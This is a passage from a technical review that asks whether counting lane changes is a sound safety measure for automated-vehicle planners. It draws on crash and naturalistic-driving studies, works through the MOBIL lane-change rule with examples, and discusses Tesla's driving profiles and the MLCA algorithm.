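The widest definition of a lane-change crash covers 539,000 police-reported crashes, or one per 1.8 million lane changes, but it includes many turning and parking crashes, which don't belong in the calculation. Counting only the 207,000 crashes that began with an intentional lane change gives one per 4.7 million.

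This is an estimate of p, the crash risk per lane change in the formula n × p + s from the first section. It is based on 16 volunteers from one part of Virginia, who knew about the cameras and had agreed to drive legally. The table shows how much changing each assumption separately affects the second figure.

| Assumption | Lane changes per crash |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 4.7 million |
| Include merging and passing crashes | 3.8 million |
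| Count both halves of a quick pass, and every lane crossed | 5.5 million |
| Everyone drives like the commuter who changed lanes least (0.16 per mile) | 2.1 million |
| Everyone drives like the commuter who changed lanes most (0.50 per mile) | 6.5 million |
| The national rate is half the commuters' rate | 2.3 million |
| Add unreported crashes | 1.6 million |

The table includes a halved rate because the commuters used roads with at least two lanes in each direction. Many American roads have only one, so the national rate is probably well below 0.36, though half is a guess. The last row uses an estimate, cited by Fitch and colleagues, that another 386,000 lane-change crashes a year go unreported. The estimate dates from the early 1990s and is probably the least certain number in the table.

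These two corrections are the largest, and both raise the estimated risk. Together they give one crash per 0.8 million lane changes. Overall, roughly one in a million to one in several million lane changes by human drivers leads to a crash, and most of these crashes are minor.

For comparison, 12.1 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes in 1999, or one for every 220,000 miles driven. On the starting estimate, one lane change adds about as much crash risk as driving an extra 76 metres (250 feet). Even if the risk per lane change is six times higher, it equals that of less than 500 metres of driving. So a driver who detours a mile to avoid a few lane changes probably makes the trip slightly more dangerous.

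These averages cover very different lane changes. In the commuter study, 95 percent had the lowest severity rating, and the other 426 included all those with a vehicle close by or approaching quickly. If all the crash risk came from those 426, each would be about 20 times as risky as the average, with one crash per 230,000 such changes, and skipping the other 95 percent would prevent no crashes. The real split must be less extreme, since a driver can also misjudge a distant car.

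*Driver Behavior During Overtaking Maneuvers from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* used software to find 326,238 lane changes by 45 of the drivers in that study. Dividing by the 51 near-crashes in planned lane changes gives one near-crash per 6,400 lane changes. The true rate is probably lower, because the near-crashes came from all the drivers and the lane changes from only 45. If all the drivers changed lanes as often as the commuters, 0.36 times per mile, their 2 million miles would give one near-crash per 14,000 lane changes. By either estimate, there are hundreds of near-crashes for every crash that reaches a police report.

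### A larger study

The Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) later filmed 3,545 people on the same principle. According to the project's *Overview*, the data cover about 35 million miles, 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. That is fewer than two near-crashes per crash, compared with eleven in the 100-Car Study. Definitions probably explain some of the difference. According to *Crashing Left vs. Right*, which analyses the SHRP 2 events, the project's definition of a crash includes any case in which a tyre left the roadway. An evaluator therefore can't use the ratio of near-crashes to crashes from one study to convert counts from another.

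*Investigating Lane Change Behaviors and Difficulties for Senior Drivers* compared SHRP 2 drivers aged 18 to 29, 30 to 49 and 70 to 94, and found that many in every age group began to change lanes without looking over their shoulder or in the side mirror. This is consistent with the older data on mirror use.

SHRP 2 is still too small to check the crash risk directly. At 0.36 lane changes per mile, its drivers would have made about 12.6 million. If one in 4.7 million leads to a police-reported crash, the data should contain about three such crashes.

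## Florida road data: whether more lane changing means more crashes

Filmed drivers have too few crashes to show whether changing lanes more often is dangerous. Police records for a stretch of road include more crashes, because thousands of people drive on it every day and the records cover years. Researchers can therefore check whether stretches with more lane changing also have more crashes.

Testing whether more lane changing means more crashes takes a lot of data. *Predicting Lane Change Intensity within Urban Interchange Influence Areas (IIA)* (Rouphail, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 1,373 lane changes an hour at fifteen freeway sites, twelve in North Carolina and three in Los Angeles. At that rate for ten hours a day, a site would have about 5 million lane changes a year. The previous section's starting estimate was one police-reported lane-change crash per 4.7 million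 lane changes, so such a site would average about one a year. With that average, a site has a 37 percent chance of no crashes in a given year and a 26 percent chance of two or more, so one year of data from one site is almost useless.

### Hillsborough County

Han and Abdel-Aty (2025), in *Segment Level Safety Analysis Using Lane-Changing Behavior and Driving Volatility Features*, studied urban arterials in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. An arterial is a main road, usually with traffic signals and driveways, so the results may not carry over to freeways. The driving data came from connected vehicles, which are ordinary cars that transmit their position and speed.

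Position data don't directly show which lane a car is in, because a satellite position can be wrong by a metre or more and a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide. Han and Abdel-Aty identified lane changes with a constrained Gaussian mixture, which sorts the sideways positions of passing cars into bell-shaped clusters, roughly one per lane. A car whose track moves from one cluster to the next has probably changed lanes, though a car that wanders within a wide lane can look much the same.

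They treated the two directions of each road separately, which matches northbound driving with northbound crashes. Then they modelled the number of crashes on each segment. Models of this kind have the form

expected crashes = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where each x is a feature of the segment, such as its traffic volume or how often drivers accelerate hard there, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. Because of the exponential, the effects multiply. If the coefficient for some risky behaviour were 0.1, each additional unit of it would go with about 10.5 percent more crashes.

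For rear-end and sideswipe crashes, Han and Abdel-Aty used a negative binomial model, which allows crash counts to vary more between segments than pure chance would produce. They estimated the two types together, since a segment with an unmeasured problem, such as poor lighting, may have more of both. For speeding crashes they used a model that allows for the many segments with none. They highlight four results:

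- Segments where a high proportion of cars moved in free flow tended to have fewer rear-end and sideswipe crashes.
- Segments where stop-and-go cars fluctuated more in their driving had more rear-end crashes.
- Segments with more risky right lane changes combined with hard acceleration had more sideswipe crashes.
- Segments with more aggressive speeding had more speeding crashes.

The Florida results concern risky lane changes, not the total number of lane changes. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Modeling with CV Driving Behaviors*, Han's overview of the project, also lists "risky lane-changings" among the features in the segment models, alongside speeding and volatility (how erratically people drive). An evaluator therefore can't use this evidence to justify counting every lane change.

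The plain count would probably predict crashes less well, because most lane changes are harmless. Among the filmed commuters in the previous section, about one lane change in twenty began with a vehicle close by or approaching quickly. If drivers on a segment make 100 lane changes an hour and 5 of them are risky, doubling the risky ones raises the total only to 105, and normal hourly variation would hide the change.

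The direction also makes sense. On an American arterial, the right lane contains buses, cars slowing for driveways and cars that have just turned onto the road. A driver who pulls right and accelerates hard is often passing another driver on the side where that driver least expects it. The three lane-change crashes in the 100-Car Study also began with a pass on the right.

However, the model compares road segments, and the drivers who made the risky lane changes may not be the ones who crashed. A segment with many driveways could cause both impatient lane changes and sideswipes. If so, discouraging the lane changes would prevent fewer crashes than the model implies.

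Han's dissertation, *Predicting Safety and Mobility Parameters Based on Comprehensive Analytics* (2026), similarly reports that risky turning plays a critical role in intersection crashes. The route determines most turns, so few people would grade a driver on the total number. The same reasoning applies to mandatory lane changes.

### A study that assumed lane changes are risky

Shirinzadeh Dastgiri and Dixon (2020), in *Development of Analytic Method to Determine Weaving Patterns for Safety Analysis*, also studied arterials, this time near freeway interchanges, to find out which road designs are safest. They assumed that lane changing is a risk and based their safety measure on it rather than on crash counts.

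They simulated three real sites in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator, and varied the traffic volume, the driveways, the median and the control of right turns. This gave 150 scenarios. With ten runs of each and four road segments per site, they had 6,000 data points. They divided each segment into five equal parts, counted the lane changes in each part, and calculated

flux = 100 × standard deviation / mean.

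Flux measures how unevenly the lane changes are spread, and it doesn't rise with their number. If drivers make 10 lane changes in each of a segment's five parts, 50 in all, the flux is 0. If they make 1 in each of four parts and 6 in the last, 10 in all, the flux is 100. The second segment has a fifth as many lane changes but a far worse safety score. Shirinzadeh Dastgiri and Dixon reason that the risk builds up when lane changes happen close together. This is plausible, but it is a different claim from saying that more lane changes mean more crashes.

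They then used regression to estimate how road design affects flux. Each extra driveway raised flux by 14.6 on segments leading to a freeway on-ramp, and they concluded that fewer driveways could make these segments safer. A right-turn lane raised flux by 27.7 on the same segments but lowered it by 29.9 on segments leading away from an off-ramp.

The models cannot be used to test the assumption that more lane changing means more crashes, because they include no crashes. The regression would have produced the same coefficients and advice about driveways even if lane changes were harmless or prevented crashes. Crash records from the twelve real segments would have allowed a test, though a weak one because there are so few segments.

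Shirinzadeh Dastgiri and Dixon cite a 1970 study of real crashes by Cirillo, which found that the crash rate on urban freeways rose with the proportion of vehicles merging or exiting. More lane changing went with more crashes there, but merging and exiting are mandatory, so a planner can do them better or worse but can't skip them.

### Why a congested road can have fewer lane changes

Rouphail and colleagues filmed their freeway sites mostly from drones and bridges and counted the lane changes in five-minute intervals. Lane changes became rarer as congestion grew, probably because gaps are smaller in a queue and the next lane is often no faster. They were also rare in light traffic, since there were few cars to make them.

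Traffic density, the number of vehicles per mile of lane, makes it difficult to compare roads because it affects both lane changes and crashes, a problem called confounding. When a quiet road becomes moderately busy, both can rise simply because there are more cars, so lane changing looks more dangerous than it is. When the road becomes congested, lane changes fall, but conflicts may rise because drivers have to brake for queues. This makes lane changing look safer than it is.

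The effect can even reverse the apparent relationship, as in this invented example:

| Segment | Traffic | Lane changes per hour | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free-flowing | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | Free-flowing | 1,500 | 3 |
| C | Congested | 400 | 6 |
| D | Congested | 600 | 9 |

In each pair of segments, A and B or C and D, the one with 50 percent more lane changes also has 50 percent more crashes. But the two free-flowing segments have far more lane changes and far fewer crashes than the two congested ones. A researcher who plotted all four without knowing the traffic conditions would conclude that lane changing prevents crashes.

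Han and Abdel-Aty found fewer crashes on Florida arterial segments with more free-flowing cars. If drivers there also change lanes more in free flow than in queues, as drivers did on the freeways that Rouphail and colleagues filmed, the safer segments could easily have more lane changes.

Road layout is another confounder. In the freeway data, the best predictor of total lane changes was the minimum number that vehicles entering and leaving by the ramps had to make. Where this minimum was below 450 an hour, drivers made about 400 lane changes an hour in total. Where it was higher, they made about 1,800. An automated car tested on a route full of interchanges will therefore change lanes more often than the same car on a rural interstate.

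Crashes can also cause lane changes. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) models what drivers do when they come upon a crash. If a researcher compares five-minute periods on the same road, a period with a crash may have more lane changes because drivers are steering around the crash.

### Interstate 4, lane by lane

Comparing lanes on the same road at the same time can reduce confounding. *Lane-by-Lane Analysis of Crash Occurrence* (2011) did this for 184 sideswipe and 605 rear-end crashes on Interstate 4 in Orlando. It used five-minute averages from loop detectors, wires in the road surface that register passing vehicles, to estimate how likely a crash was in one lane compared with the lanes beside it. Neighbouring lanes have the same weather and time of day and mostly the same road design, so these can't explain much of the difference in crash risk between them.

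In the Interstate 4 analysis, variables related to flow, the number of vehicles passing per hour, were significant for sideswipes, while variables related to speed were significant for rear-end crashes. This is consistent with the data from Florida arterials, where the two kinds of crash were also associated with different behaviour. But loop detectors do not record lane changes, so the analysis uses the flow in each lane as a stand-in. Flow could instead matter simply because a fuller lane has more cars to sideswipe.

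*Short term safety analysis and interdependencies* covers more recent crashes on Interstate 4, from February 2022 to February 2024. It models crash frequency by lane, for both express and general lanes, from detector data and road geometry. Crash frequencies in the two types of lane were linked, especially at the access points where drivers cross between them. Lane changes are concentrated at these points, which hints that they affect crash frequency. However, drivers there are also speeding up, slowing down and reading signs, and the analysis cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of lane changes.

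Other researchers have used lane-changing conflicts, in which vehicles came close to colliding, instead of lane changes. *Bivariate Bayesian hierarchical extreme value modeling* estimated crashes from these and rear-end conflicts on 14 curved segments of the Yinkun freeway in China. Extreme value methods fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to estimate how often the margin would reach zero, meaning a crash. The estimates were more accurate when the model analyzed both kinds of conflict together.

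### What a valid proxy would need

An evaluator who wants to use lane-change frequency as a safety proxy needs three things to be true:

1. It predicts crashes.
2. The relationship holds across traffic conditions.
3. The relationship still holds after engineers design a planner to lower the number.

*Extracting useful information from connected vehicle data* (Kamrani, 2018) shows how to test whether a proxy predicts crashes. Kamrani measured driving volatility, defined as deviation from normal driving, from connected vehicles in Michigan and compared it with crash records at intersections. Three volatility measures were associated with more crashes after controlling for exposure and intersection layout. Controlling for exposure is essential because almost anything that increases with traffic will correlate with crashes. To be a useful proxy, lane-change frequency would have to improve a prediction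 that already includes traffic volume.

There is similar evidence for individual drivers. *Investigating relation between instantaneous driving decisions and safety critical events* used data from filmed driving and found that drivers whose sideways and forward movements were more volatile were more likely to be in a crash or similar event. Volatility measures how abruptly a car moves, so a driver could make many smooth lane changes and still have low volatility.

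Lane-change frequency has trouble meeting the second requirement because the count depends so much on the place. Rouphail and colleagues predicted the lane changes at each site using a model fitted to the other fourteen. The typical error was 18 to 48 percent of the average at the North Carolina sites and 168 percent at the Los Angeles weaving section, where entering and exiting vehicles cross paths. A planner will also tend to change lanes less in a rush-hour queue than on the same road at noon, without being any safer. Evaluators should at least compare planners on the same roads in the same traffic.

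The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and even the better predictor from Florida could fall short of it. Engineers might penalise a planner for hard acceleration during lane changes because roads where human drivers do this have more sideswipes. In the first section's truck example, the ego vehicle could pull out safely, with about 17 metres to spare, by accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared. If it accelerates at only 1 metre per second squared, the new follower closes the entire 50-metre gap, and the cars touch unless the other driver brakes. Waiting is better than either, but a planner that pulls out gently to avoid the penalty makes the lane change more dangerous.

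How lane changes are reduced also matters. Rouphail and colleagues simulated an extra lane on a busy section of Interstate 40 near Raleigh, and lane changes fell by 22 percent. Exiting drivers could get into position earlier, and drivers staying on the freeway made fewer discretionary changes. The new lane removed some of the reasons to change lanes. A planner with a penalty for changing lanes still has to deal with a slow truck ahead or an upcoming exit some other way.

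Records of ordinary driving can't show whether the third requirement holds, since nobody in Hillsborough County was trying to lower a lane-change score. An evaluator would have to run the same planner on the same roads in similar traffic at two settings, one of which makes it change lanes less readily. The evaluator would also have to count every kind of crash or serious conflict, including rear-end ones, because a car that stays in its lane may avoid one kind but have another. Simulation makes this test inexpensive, but the results are only reliable if the simulated drivers behave realistically.

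## MOBIL and Tesla's driving profiles: setting how readily a car changes lanes

MOBIL, a lane-change rule, is easy to test at two settings because a single number controls how readily the car changes lanes. Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing published the rule, whose name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", in 2007. They wrote it for simulated traffic, but researchers also use it in automated driving. For example, *MOBIL-based Traffic Prediction and Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Highway Driving* describes a controller that uses MOBIL to predict how an automated car and its neighbours may move sideways.

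MOBIL decides only whether a car should change lanes right now. In *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, Treiber and Kesting (2010) explain that they left out route planning and lane-change preparation to keep the rule simple. This basic form covers discretionary lane changes, so a planner needs another method to get the car to its exit.

### The safety test

MOBIL first checks whether the lane change would make the new follower brake harder than a set limit. If so, the ego vehicle stays in its lane. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, put the limit at about 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), twice what they consider comfortable braking for a normal driver.

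To predict how hard the new follower would brake, MOBIL needs a car-following model, which is a formula for how a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Any reasonable one will do. Kesting and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the distance to the vehicle ahead, and Δv how fast the driver is closing on it. The driver would like to keep a distance s*, which is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a preferred time gap T, and an extra amount when the driver is catching up. The maximum acceleration is a, and the comfortable braking rate is b. For a normal driver, Kesting and colleagues set v₀ at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), T at 1.5 seconds, s₀ at 2 metres, a at 1.4 m/s² and b at 2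 m/s².

In the first section's truck example, the new follower is 50 metres back, travelling at 30 metres per second and closing at 10. The desired distance s* is about 137 metres, and the formula gives braking of about 10 m/s², roughly the most a car can manage on a dry road. MOBIL therefore keeps the ego vehicle behind the truck. At these speeds, the new follower would have to be at least 76 metres back for the lane change to pass the test. If it were travelling at the ego vehicle's 20 metres per second, 17 metres would be enough.

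The answer is sensible, but the predicted braking is far too high. A driver braking steadily over the 50 metres would need only 1 m/s² to slow to 20 metres per second. The formula gives ten times that because the simulated driver tries to restore a comfortable distance at once. Treiber and Kesting list this overreaction to cut-ins as one of the model's flaws and point to a modified version that corrects it. With the same limit of 4 m/s², a planner that predicted steady braking would let the car pull out, but one that used the Intelligent Driver Model would not. An evaluator therefore can't judge the risk from the limit alone and also needs to know which model predicts the braking.

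### The incentive test

If the lane change passes the safety test, MOBIL checks whether it is worthwhile. It compares each driver's acceleration with and without the lane change:

ego vehicle's gain + politeness × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

The old follower is the vehicle behind the ego vehicle in its current lane. A loss counts as a negative gain. Politeness is a number that sets how much the other two drivers' gains count toward the score, and the threshold is the smallest score at which the car changes lanes.

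Suppose the ego vehicle would gain 0.7 m/s² by changing lanes. The new follower would lose 0.8, because it has to ease off, and the old follower would gain 0.3, because the slower car ahead of it has gone. With politeness at 0.5, the score is

0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.3) = 0.45.

At a threshold of 0.1 the car changes lanes. At a threshold of 0.5 it stays.

The safety test depends on how hard the new follower would have to brake after the lane change, not on the 0.8 m/s² of acceleration that driver loses. If the driver was accelerating at 0.2 m/s² and would now brake at 0.6, the lane change passes easily. If the driver was already braking at 3.5 m/s² for some other reason, the same loss raises the braking to 4.3, and the car has to stay in its lane.

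With politeness at 0, the driver considers only their own acceleration, which Treiber and Kesting note is what most other lane-changing models assume. The score is then 0.7, and the car changes lanes at either threshold. With politeness at 1, everyone's acceleration counts equally and the score falls to 0.2. Above 1, a driver may accept a worse lane to help the others. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a threshold of 0.1 and separate politeness values, 1 for the vehicle at the side and 0.5 for the one behind. If these are the new and the old follower, the score in the example is 0.05 and the car stays in its lane.

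### What the threshold controls

Treiber and Kesting describe the threshold as a kind of inertia that stops a car from changing lanes for a marginal advantage. It also stops a car from weaving back and forth. In *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing*, Georgantas (2016) simulated a Dutch motorway on which the cars reconsidered their lane every 0.4 seconds. With no threshold, a car choosing between two almost equally good lanes could switch whenever one became slightly better. Lecture notes from Mustansiriyah University (2023) give preventing such "frantic" lane changing as a reason for the threshold.

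If nothing else has changed, the score for moving back is the negative of the score for moving over, because everyone who gained from the first move loses the same amount in the second. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², the score for moving back has to rise by more than 0.2 m/s² before the car will return, and with a threshold of 0.5 it has to rise by more than 1.

The threshold therefore strongly affects how often the car changes lanes, and the safety limit mostly determines how dangerous each change can be. The table shows four invented opportunities to change lanes, with politeness set to 0.5 and the safety limit to 4 m/s².

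| Opportunity | Ego vehicle's gain | New follower, before → after | Old follower's gain | Score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slightly slow car ahead, next lane empty | 0.3 | none | 0 | 0.30 | Changes | Stays |
| B: the worked example | 0.7 | +0.2 → −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Changes | Stays |
| C: braking behind a slow van, car coming up in the next lane | 3.0 | 0 → −3.5 | 0 | 1.25 | Changes | Changes |
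| D: the same, but that car is closer | 3.0 | 0 → −4.5 | 0 | 0.75 | Stays (unsafe) | Stays (unsafe) |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the number of lane changes from three to one. It removes a move into an empty lane and one that made another driver ease off the accelerator, but leaves C, in which another driver has to brake hard. If C carries nearly all the crash risk, cutting lane changes by two-thirds makes the car hardly any safer.

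Lowering the safety limit from 4 to 3 m/s² has the opposite effect. It removes C, the worst lane change, and leaves A and B, so the count falls only from three to two. In the first section's formula, n × p + s, the threshold mostly changes n, the number of lane changes, and the safety limit mostly changes p, the average risk of each.

A stricter safety limit also lowers the count a little, so the separation isn't perfect. Politeness affects both. If it rises from 0.5 to 1 with the threshold still at 0.1, C's score becomes −0.5 and the car stays behind the van, while A and B still go ahead. Higher politeness removes the lane changes that slow other drivers most. This may help explain why, in two studies cited by *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022), automated cars with high politeness improved both traffic flow and safety.

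A high threshold can also block lane changes that would improve safety. For example, a car may be about to brake at 2 m/s² behind a slowing vehicle when it would need to brake at only 1.6 m/s² in the next lane, which is empty. The gain is 0.4 m/s², so with a threshold of 0.5 m/s² the car stays in its lane. The car would also stay in front of a tailgater if, by moving over, the tailgater would gain 1 m/s² and the car would lose 0.1 m/s², because with politeness at 0.5 the score is again 0.4 m/s².

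Thresholds can be much higher than this. Georgantas tried 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 m/s². A car following a truck at a steady speed has zero acceleration, and with the normal parameters above it can accelerate at no more than 1.4 m/s². Its own gain from changing lanes could therefore never reach a threshold of 2.0 m/s², even if the next lane were empty. It would change lanes only if it was already braking or if the driver behind stood to gain a lot.

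Georgantas judged the settings by travel time, and a simulation of this kind couldn't have shown much about crashes. Kesting and colleagues point out that drivers in the usual traffic models are rational and avoid collisions, and that the occasional crashes in such simulations have no predictive value. If the car-following model never crashes, MOBIL doesn't either, whatever its threshold. The same limitation applies whenever MOBIL is used as a baseline for comparing planners, as in MLCA, a simulation in which fewer lane changes count as safer driving.

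Georgantas also argues that the incentive test is a safety check, because a car changes lanes only if it can then accelerate more or brake less, so the new lane must be safer. This is right when the car is braking for an obstacle, but less convincing when it is following a slightly slower car, since being able to go faster doesn't make a lane safer. The argument also fails when politeness is above 0, because the car may then accept a worse lane to help the driver behind.

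Traffic rules also affect how many lane changes a car makes. Where drivers must keep right except to overtake, Treiber and Kesting add a bias that makes moving left harder and moving right easier. With a threshold of 0.1 and a bias of 0.3, a move to the left needs a score above 0.4, while a move to the right needs only a score above −0.2. The car therefore returns to the right lane after overtaking even if that is slightly worse for it. The same planner could easily make more lane changes in Germany than in Texas without being more dangerous.

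### Costs, waiting times and early positioning

Many planners, unlike MOBIL, generate a set of possible paths for the next several seconds, penalize each one for lost time, discomfort and closeness to other vehicles, and choose the path with the lowest total penalty. To discourage needless lane changes, engineers add a fixed penalty to every path that includes one. This penalty is similar to MOBIL's threshold, which TU Delft's lecture slides *Lateral driving behaviour* label the "cost of changing lane".

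MOBIL considers only the acceleration available at the current moment, while a planner with a lane-change cost can compare travel times over the road ahead. Suppose the lane-change cost is equivalent to 5 seconds of travel time and the car's desired speed is 30 metres per second. Over the next 2 kilometres, staying behind a truck at 20 metres per second would add 33 seconds, so the car overtakes. Staying behind a car at 29 metres per second would add about 2 seconds, so it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², MOBIL would overtake in both cases, because even in the second case the car could accelerate at about 0.18 m/s² in an empty lane. If the truck is going to leave the road in 200 metres, a planner that predicts this will stay behind it, since the delay is only 3 seconds.

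Looking further ahead also avoids a problem Georgantas describes, in which a driver changes lanes for a short-term gain and gets stuck behind a slow heavy vehicle. A fixed penalty for changing lanes may also apply to mandatory lane changes. A planner that penalises moving towards its exit as much as overtaking will put off the move, and the engineers then have to add a larger penalty for missing the exit.

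Another method is a waiting time, during which the car may not return to the lane it has just left. This is easy to program and stops the weaving that a threshold is meant to stop, but it doesn't adjust to traffic. The filmed commuters in Virginia often completed a pass within 45 seconds. On such passes, a car with a 45-second waiting time would have to stay in the passing lane longer than they did, perhaps with faster traffic behind it. The rule also needs an emergency exception so that the car can move back if something is blocking the new lane.

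A planner can also reduce lane changes by getting into position for an exit early. Jakob Erdmann, of the German Aerospace Center, describes how the traffic simulator SUMO does this. It gives the highest priority to urgent moves to follow the route, then to helping other drivers follow theirs, then to maintaining speed, then to keeping right. The lowest priority goes to non-urgent moves towards the route, which the car makes only to avoid urgent ones later. Urgency depends on the distance left, the number of lane changes needed and the traffic.

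Human drivers also spread these moves over a long distance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Behavior in Freeway Off-Ramp Areas*, examined 433 lane changes that drivers in Shanghai made before exits on four-lane freeways. Most moves out of the leftmost lane began between 2,300 and 470 metres before the ramp. At 30 metres per second, a driver who starts at 2,300 metres has 77 seconds to make three lane changes and can let a poor gap go by, but one who starts at 470 metres has 16 seconds.

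Drivers near an exit still overtake. Zhang and colleagues modelled whether a driver in one of the two middle lanes would move left, away from the exit, or right, towards it. The odds of moving left were about six times as high if the vehicle ahead in the right lane was a heavy one, and each extra 100 metres to the exit raised them by about a third. Moving left to pass a truck is a discretionary lane change, but it adds a mandatory one, because the driver must then cross one more lane to reach the exit, with less road left to do it. Moving to the exit lane early avoids both, though the last kilometre will be slower. It reduces the number of lane changes without making the remaining ones more hurried, as a high threshold would.

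### Sloth and Mad Max

Tesla offers drivers a similar control. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human watches, and drivers choose a profile for how it behaves. According to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025), the profiles in the driver's manual were Chill, Standard and Hurry. In October 2025, version 14.1.2 added Sloth below Chill and Mad Max above Hurry. The release notes, which The Autopian's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max Mode' Will Ignore Speed Limits, Sense* reproduces, describe Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", and Sloth as having lower speeds and "more conservative lane selection than CHILL". Earlier versions of the software also had a setting that minimised lane changes for a single trip.

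Tesla could have produced "more frequent lane changes" in two ways. It may have lowered something like MOBIL's threshold, so that the car moves for smaller advantages into gaps as good as before. Or it may have relaxed something like the safety limit, so that the car accepts gaps it would otherwise refuse. In the table above, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 adds lane changes A and B, and raising the safety limit from 4 to 5 m/s² adds D. Only raising the safety limit makes another driver brake harder than before. The release notes give no figures for either setting, or for how many lane changes each profile makes.

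Speed also makes the profiles harder to compare. According to Tesla's notes, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. SlashGear describes a video of a car in Mad Max mode doing 84 mph in a 65 mph zone, and The Autopian describes one doing 82 mph in a 55 mph zone. A car with a higher target speed has more vehicles to overtake, even if its threshold is the same. For a car following another at 28 m/s (63 mph) with an empty lane beside it, the Intelligent Driver Model gives a gain from changing lanes of 0.34 m/s² if the target speed is 30 m/s, and 0.99 m/s² if it is 38 m/s (85 mph, the most that SlashGear's source says Mad Max will do). With a threshold of 0.5 m/s², the car would overtake only with the higher target speed.

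So if Mad Max turned out to crash more often than Chill, the cause might be its higher speed or its extra lane changes. A car in Sloth drives slowly and makes few lane changes itself, but drivers who catch up with it have to change lanes to get past, and its count doesn't include those lane changes.

NHTSA told Reuters within days of the release that it was "in contact with the manufacturer to gather additional information" and that the human driver remained fully responsible, SlashGear reports. The agency does not appear to have announced any result since.

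NHTSA also has a broader investigation of the software, which it opened before Mad Max came out. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigation opened on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million vehicles. It concerns traffic violations such as driving through red lights. In December 2025 the agency told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that investigators would assess how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. By March 2026 the case included 58 incidents and was still open, according to Electrek. Any finding would concern the software as a whole, and wouldn't show whether the Mad Max profile makes a difference.

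Tesla does not appear to have published crash rates by profile. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's crash figures for the software overall misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation.

Tesla probably has enough driving data to compare crash rates between profiles. By the first section's calculation, detecting a 20 percent difference in police-reported crashes takes about 168 million miles per profile, or 58 miles for each of 2.88 million vehicles. But comparing crashes per mile directly would be misleading, because people who choose Mad Max probably differ from people who choose Sloth and may use it on different roads. One user quoted by SlashGear recommends Mad Max for heavy traffic. A fairer comparison would randomly assign profiles to willing drivers, keep the top speed the same, and vary only how readily the car changes lanes.

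## MLCA: a simulation that treats fewer lane changes as safer driving

Comparing settings in simulation is cheaper than assigning Tesla profiles to real drivers. Abtahi and Azim used simulation to test their Minimizing Lane Change Algorithm (MLCA), which keeps an automated car in its lane for as long as it can. They treat the number of lane changes as a measure of safety.

The MLCA researchers have in mind a car that joins a five-lane highway from a ramp, moves to the middle lane and drives about 10 km. They want it to stay in that lane if possible, partly because each lane change adds uncertainty. They also argue that if automated cars share information by radio, one car that misses an obstacle and changes lanes can set off a chain of sudden moves by the others. They expect fewer lane changes to smooth traffic and shorten everyone's trip, because each change takes time and road space.

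Neither of these reasons applies to every lane change. The chain reaction starts with a car that failed to detect an obstacle, and such a car is dangerous even if it stays in its lane. Lane changes slow traffic when they make other drivers brake, but a car that moves into an empty lane delays nobody and gets past the truck sooner.

### How the algorithm decides

MLCA uses four yes-or-no signals: whether the car needs to move, whether it can wait, whether the left side is clear and whether the right side is clear. The car is always in one of four states, called Idle, Waiting, Moving Left and Moving Right. At each step, the algorithm applies these rules:

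1. If the car doesn't need to move, it goes to Idle.
2. If it is in Idle and can wait, it goes to Waiting. If it can't wait, it goes to Moving Left when the left is clear, and otherwise to Moving Right when the right is clear.
3. If it is in Waiting and either side is clear, it goes back to Idle.
4. If it is in Moving Left or Moving Right and that side is no longer clear, it goes to Idle.

The table applies the rules to the truck example from the first section. The ego vehicle starts in Idle and has no lane to its right.

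| Step | What is happening | Needs to move | Can wait | Left clear | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fast car approaches | Yes | Yes | No | Waiting |
| 2 | The fast car passes | Yes | Yes | No | Waiting |
| 3 | The left lane is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Idle |
| 4 | The left lane is still empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waiting |
| 5 | The left lane is still empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Idle |
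| 6 | The truck brakes hard | Yes | No | Yes | Moving Left |

From step 3 the ego vehicle alternates between Idle and Waiting, and neither state moves it sideways. It pulls out at step 6, with the truck braking in front of it, although it could have pulled out at step 3 with no other vehicle nearby. The rule prevents some lane changes, because the truck may leave the road before the ego vehicle pulls out. It makes the others later and more rushed, so it can lower the number of lane changes while raising the risk of each.

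The result depends almost entirely on the signals, which Abtahi and Azim don't define. If a car can always wait behind a truck, it never overtakes. If it can't wait once it has lost ten seconds, it may overtake about as often as any other car. They also don't say how large a gap has to be, or how slowly the new follower must be closing, for a side to count as clear. MOBIL has a threshold and a safety limit to settle these questions. In MLCA, whoever writes the code has to settle them, though Abtahi and Azim describe it as a conceptual algorithm rather than a practical one.

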